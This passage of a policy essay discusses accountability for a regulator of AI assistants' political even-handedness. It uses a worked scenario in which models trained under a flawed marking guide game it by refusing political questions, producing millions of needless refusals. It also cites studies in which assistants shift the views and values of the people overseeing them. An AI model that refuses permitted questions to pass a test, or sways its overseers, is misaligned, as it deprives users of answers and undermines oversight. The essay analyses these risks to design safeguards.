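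One mechanism can also partly replace another. *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation*, from the American think tank AEI, argues that rules nobody may change for a set period can partly substitute for protecting a regulator's members from removal. A president who dismissed the members would then have to wait to get a different rule. This is attractive now that the US Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss commissioners at will, but mistakes in a rule fixed for five years can't be corrected until the five years are up.

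Forums that rely on the same evidence can also all make the same mistake. Suppose a committee, a court, an audit office and a renewal vote each have a 50% chance of detecting a particular flaw in the even-handedness rule. If these chances are independent, the flaw will be detected 94% of the time (1 − 0.5^4). But if all four rely on the norms body's own tests, and those tests have a 40% chance of missing the flaw, the figure drops to 56%. Adding a fifth forum would raise it only to 58%. Halving the tests' chance of missing the flaw would raise it to 75%, so a legislature with money for one more safeguard should probably spend it on a second, independent set of tests.

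### Conflicting demands

Forums can agree on the facts and still want different things from a regulator. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, distinguished five meanings of "accountability". For the norms body, they would mean transparency (publishing what it does), liability (facing consequences for failure), controllability (doing what the legislature wants), responsibility (following the law) and responsiveness (meeting the public's needs). Koppell argued that an organisation becomes less effective when these expectations conflict, and he called this condition "multiple accountabilities disorder".

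His case study was ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which administers the internet's address directory. ICANN drew heavy criticism in its first four years, and its leaders struggled with incompatible ideas of what they had to answer for. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN Inc accountability and participation in the governance of critical internet resources*, described how ICANN responded to such concerns by adding opportunities for public comment, review and participation. Mueller asked whether that was enough, given that private corporations usually answer to members or shareholders, to competitors, or to an outside regulator. Ordinary internet users own no shares in ICANN and cannot switch to a rival address directory, so more chances to comment did not give them any power over the result.

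The norms body could face the same difficulty over a single complaint. Suppose a political party alleges, three weeks before an election, that a popular assistant misdescribes the party's tax policy. A committee wants a ruling before the vote, while a court would expect the developer to have time to respond. The chair might try to satisfy both by quickly issuing a "provisional concern" with no findings and no penalty. This would give voters almost no information and still be unfair to the developer.

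Conflict of this kind is common but far from universal. In *Conflictual Accountability*, Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021) surveyed the heads of government agencies in Australia and six European countries, and 496 of the 1,096 they invited completed the survey. Each rated how relevant 18 possible forums were to the agency's most important task, then indicated whether the relevant ones held similar or different views. Nearly all the heads felt answerable to many forums, but only about half thought the forums wanted different things. Few answers fell between similar and different. Larger agencies and those with regulatory tasks reported more conflict, so a norms body should expect its forums to disagree.

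Where agency heads saw conflict, ministries sent more senior people to meet them, agencies put more effort into their relations with outside groups, and both gathered and read more information. The extra information is a benefit, because a chair who expects criticism from opposite directions has a reason to understand both. The other responses are more worrying for an independent regulator, because conflict over its work seems to attract ministers' attention just when it most needs distance from them. However, the survey measured agency heads' perceptions at one time, so it cannot show that conflict caused any of this behaviour.

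Cutting the number of forums would not necessarily help. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, argue that conflicting demands matter as well as the number of forums, and that a single forum can make them. A committee might tell the norms body both to act faster and to consult more widely. A better remedy is for the statute to rank the body's duties. It could provide that the developer's right to reply takes priority over any deadline and lasts 48 hours during an election campaign.

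### Overload and neglect

Each forum also takes up the regulator's time. If the committee, the auditors and the ministry each want test results in a different format, staff who should be testing assistants will spend their time rewriting reports. The regulator could reduce this work by keeping one public file of tests, complaints and decisions for every forum to use. Relying on a shared file would make the forums more likely to make the same errors, though, so auditors should still check it against the original records.

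A forum may also have full legal powers and not bother to use them. Thomas Schillemans and Madalina Busuioc named this "forum drift" in 2015, and Schillemans and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ministries sometimes had very little interest in what their agencies did. A ministry that never did the work, and gets no credit when it goes well, has little reason to read the agency's reports, although the usual theory of delegation assumes that whoever hands over a power keeps caring how the agent uses it.

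When there are many forums, neglect is easy to miss because each can assume that another is watching. Some British regulators went years without a hearing, and Australia's reviews of its financial regulators have become less frequent. The legislature could publish a calendar of every hearing, audit and review scheduled for the norms body, and require any forum that misses a date to explain why. Having to explain would be only mildly embarrassing, but at present nobody has to acknowledge many of the reviews that are missed.

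### Do independence and accountability improve a regulator's work?

*Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making* (Koop and Hanretty, 2018) tested this on competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, in 30 wealthy countries from 2005 to 2014. It used the statutes to give each authority separate scores for formal independence from politicians and formal accountability to them.

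The independence score used 18 features, such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and the source of the budget. The accountability score used 11. Ten covered duties to send plans, budgets, reports or other information to the government or parliament, and the last was whether parliament could summon the head. A statistical model gave more weight to the features that best distinguished one authority from another. The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.16), so independence and accountability are not simply opposites.

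Koop and Hanretty measured quality by the one-to-five-star ratings in the Global Competition Review, a trade publication. Its editors survey people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists, and add their own judgement. The ratings cover how well an authority investigates and analyses cases, but not whether markets became more competitive.

Authorities with more independence earned higher ratings. With every factor at its average, an authority had a 20% chance of earning at least four stars. Moving its independence into the top fifth raised the chance to just over 40%, a bigger improvement than adding 100 staff. Moving its accountability into the top fifth instead lowered the chance to 11.6%, although this negative effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. There was also no clear evidence for the theory's prediction that accountability would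 make independence work better. Further tests found no sign that the negative effect arose because governments imposed more reporting on authorities that were already failing.

The result on accountability is narrow because the score mostly measured routine reporting to politicians. It included no duty to give reasons and no performance audit. Companies in every country studied could appeal to the courts, so the comparison could not show what judicial review contributes. Koop and Hanretty suspected that generic paperwork of this kind was the problem, or that authorities had begun to anticipate politicians' wishes. A norms body should therefore be wary of having to produce many annual plans and reports, but the study gives it no reason to resist judicial review or performance audits.

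The finding on independence applies only partly to rules about values. If independence works by building expertise, it will help the norms body design a test for slant but help much less with its choices about values. If it works by making commitments credible, the finding applies to the even-handedness rule at least as well as to mergers.

It would also be hard to find anyone to give the norms body a star rating. Competition lawyers can recognise a careful cartel investigation even when their client loses, but the people who dealt with the norms body would mostly be developers' lawyers and party officials, who might rate it by whether it ruled for them. Koop and Hanretty saw no reason why their findings should hold only for competition authorities, but warned that regulators of a single sector are at greater risk of capture by it. They also thought that accountability to politicians may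 be worth having even if it lowers quality, because it keeps a link between citizens and policymakers. That argument is stronger when the policy concerns values.

### A flawed rule over five years

Even forums that do their jobs may act too late. Suppose the norms body's marking guide mistakenly counts a refusal to discuss politics as a fair answer. Developers soon notice that refusing is the easiest way to pass. The table tracks the rule from the day it takes effect, assuming the statute gives it five years.

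| Event | Month | Releases so far, one every three months | Releases so far, one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Court judgment | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Audit report | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| Sunset | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Three months between models is a cautious assumption for a large developer. A developer that released a model every month would have trained 24 models under the flawed guide before the auditors reported.

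At the hearing in month 6, the chair reports that the pass rate has risen from 70% to 82%. A well-briefed member could expose the mistake by asking how many of the passing answers were refusals, but suppose nobody does. In month 18, a court upholds a developer's complaint that "main positions" is too vague. The body rewrites the definition but leaves the marking guide alone, because no developer had reason to complain about a guide that made compliance easy. In month 24, auditors re-mark a sample of answers and find that refusals account for five of the 12 points of improvement.

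If people ask these assistants ten million political questions a month, five extra refusals per hundred questions come to 500,000 a month. The first models trained under the guide appear in month 3. If the body needs six months after the audit to consult, correct the guide and wait for retrained models, the mistake will have caused about 13.5 million extra refusals by month 30. Waiting for the sunset would have brought the total to 28.5 million. A three-year expiry date would help a little, but it would still come after the audit.

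### Faster tools

Courts can grant interim relief, which suspends a rule or a penalty while the case continues, as the Italian court did with OpenAI's fine. American judges generally ask whether the claimant is likely to win, whether she would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and how a suspension would affect others and the public. Interim relief can take weeks instead of the 18 months in the table, but it needs a claimant, and it would not have helped with the marking guide. Suspending the whole rule would also remove any benefit it was providing, perhaps during an election.

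A pilot rule limits the damage by starting small. If the even-handedness rule at first covered only assistants that together receive a tenth of political questions, the same mistake would cause 50,000 extra refusals a month, and the norms body could correct the guide before extending the rule to everyone. But most users go without protection during the pilot. The developers in it may behave better than usual, or may be unusually good at testing, so a successful pilot does not guarantee that the full rule will work.

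A triggered review starts when a measurement crosses a limit the body set in advance. Suppose assistants refused 10% of test questions before the rule, and the body tests 1,000 separate questions before the rule and 1,000 new ones every month. If a rise of three percentage points triggers a review, chance alone would trigger one in about one month in 80, while a true rise of five points would trigger one in about nine months out of ten. The body would probably catch the mistake in month 4. With the same six months for correction, the total would be 3.5 million refusals instead of 13.5 million.

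Triggered reviews seem the best of these tools for AI rules, because they need no claimant and leave the rule in force. But somebody must think of the right measurement beforehand. A regulator that believed refusals were fair answers might never have counted them. Regulators should therefore let outsiders propose triggers during the consultation and let the auditors add more later. The slower forums would still have to deal with problems nobody thought to measure.

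### People in other countries

All of these forums belong to the country that made the rule, but developers often sell the same model everywhere. The voting age in Austria has been sixteen since 2007. If a norms body elsewhere lists the voting age as a contested question, a student in Vienna who asks about it may get a careful debate over a matter her country settled long ago. It could be worse if a question that divides her country is missing from the list because few people in the regulator's country disagree about it.

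*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of accountability that help to explain the student's position. In the delegation model, those who entrusted a body with power judge how it uses that power. In the participation model, the people it affects are the judges. Within one democracy the two groups overlap heavily, so the difference seldom matters much. The rule affects the student, but she entrusted nothing to the regulator, so under the delegation model it does not have to answer to her.

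She cannot vote for the legislators who hold the hearings, and a court may not hear her case. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the First Amendment. She could comment on a draft rule but, like ICANN's users, would have no power over the outcome. Switching to another assistant might not help if the same rule covers all the popular ones.

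A user in another country is probably best protected by her own government, which can regulate the assistants she uses. This works well for large markets, but a small country has little influence over a developer that could withdraw, and two regulators may make incompatible demands of one model. Developers can handle some of the differences with system prompts that vary by location, but a tendency learned in training affects every user. The norms body could require developers to apply its list of contested questions through these prompts wherever possible, and to train models only on the general principle. It could also test assistants from accounts in several other countries and publish the results there.

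A norms body could also ask people abroad what they would want after thinking about it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a set of questions, studies balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) drew on four such polls, including a 2023 forum on chatbots with 393 American participants. The forum's questions included whether a chatbot should draw on the views of organisations in the user's country, on international ones, or on perspectives from the country that created it. A norms body could put the same questions to samples in the countries where its rule has most effect, and be required to respond to the results as it would to a significant objection. This would be better than no accountability, but still weak, because foreign participants would have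 no way to punish a bad reply.

### Overseers who use the assistants they oversee

A legislator preparing for a hearing may ask an AI assistant to summarise the objections to the even-handedness rule. If the assistant follows that rule, it will present the positions that the regulator considers "main" and may leave out an objection that the regulator considers marginal. A judge's clerk or an auditor could get the same summary. The regulator would then influence what its overseers know about it, even if nobody intended this.

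The statute can remove the most obvious part of the problem by barring the norms body from deciding how assistants discuss the body itself, its members or its rules. Subtler influence is harder to exclude, and assistants can change people's opinions without being instructed to. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six leading models for about ten minutes. Some discussed policy proposals, and a control group discussed travel. The models were not told to persuade, yet about 44% of those who discussed policy reported that the conversation had changed their views. The share was almost the same for questions about how chatbots should behave, which are the questions an overseer of the norms body would ask.

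Some of this influence may be good. The average changes tended to go in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, so the models may have informed people much as a good discussion does. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggested that models may tell users what they want to hear, but had not tested this. A committee whose members each consulted an assistant in private might therefore learn a lot without getting closer to agreement.

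A conversation can also shift the values that people bring to a decision. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Most first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything or promote any values. A comparison group read fixed considerations written by AI. Those who had talked to a model then gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to their duties to others. The shift was small to moderate (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). It had almost disappeared by the next task, but the advice people had written still contained words and ideas from their conversations.

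An overseer could wait a day between consulting an assistant and making a decision. This might let a temporary shift in values fade, but it would not remove ideas that had already entered a draft. Reviewing the draft may not be enough either. In an experiment reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers thought the writers sounded more opinionated and more competent when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. Committee members who draft a report this way might therefore sign one that sounds much more certain than they are.

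These experiments studied members of the public, and a judge who hears both sides argue for a week has far more information than someone after a ten-minute chat. But expertise may not protect everyone equally. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 participants and used chatbots that argued from a political stance. In an exploratory part of the study, people with moderate views who were open to others' arguments seemed the easiest to convince, and legislators of that kind often cast the deciding votes.

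*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning gave people some protection against a model that then tried to change their minds. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people who had read that a model was politically biased considered it less persuasive, but they also trusted AI chatbots less in general and were less willing to have one challenge their opinions again. A warning can therefore make an overseer ignore a correct answer as well as a slanted one.

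Consulting several assistants is a stronger safeguard than consulting one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three assistants has a 30% chance of leaving out an important objection to the rule. If their omissions are independent, all three will leave it out only 2.7% of the time. But suppose the rule itself makes every assistant omit the objection in 20% of cases, and other omissions are independent and just common enough to keep each assistant's total at 30%. The second and third opinions will then add confidence, but they will lower the chance of missing the objection only from 30% to about 20%.

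The evidence suggests that the major assistants influence people in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how models from six companies changed opinions, although users rated some models as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, all three assistants shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, and people's impressions of an assistant did not predict how much their values shifted. Overseers therefore cannot rely on their own sense of which assistant is influencing them.

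At least one of the AI systems that overseers use should be outside the norms body's control. Overseers could use a model that a developer saved before the draft rule appeared, and give it the recent documents it needs. The model would have its own biases, but the rule could not have caused them. A committee could also have one staff member prepare a brief from the original documents without AI, before anyone reads the AI-assisted version, and then compare the two. If the objections that appear only in the brief written without AI are mostly criticisms of the norms body, the committee should ask the body's chair about them at the next hearing.
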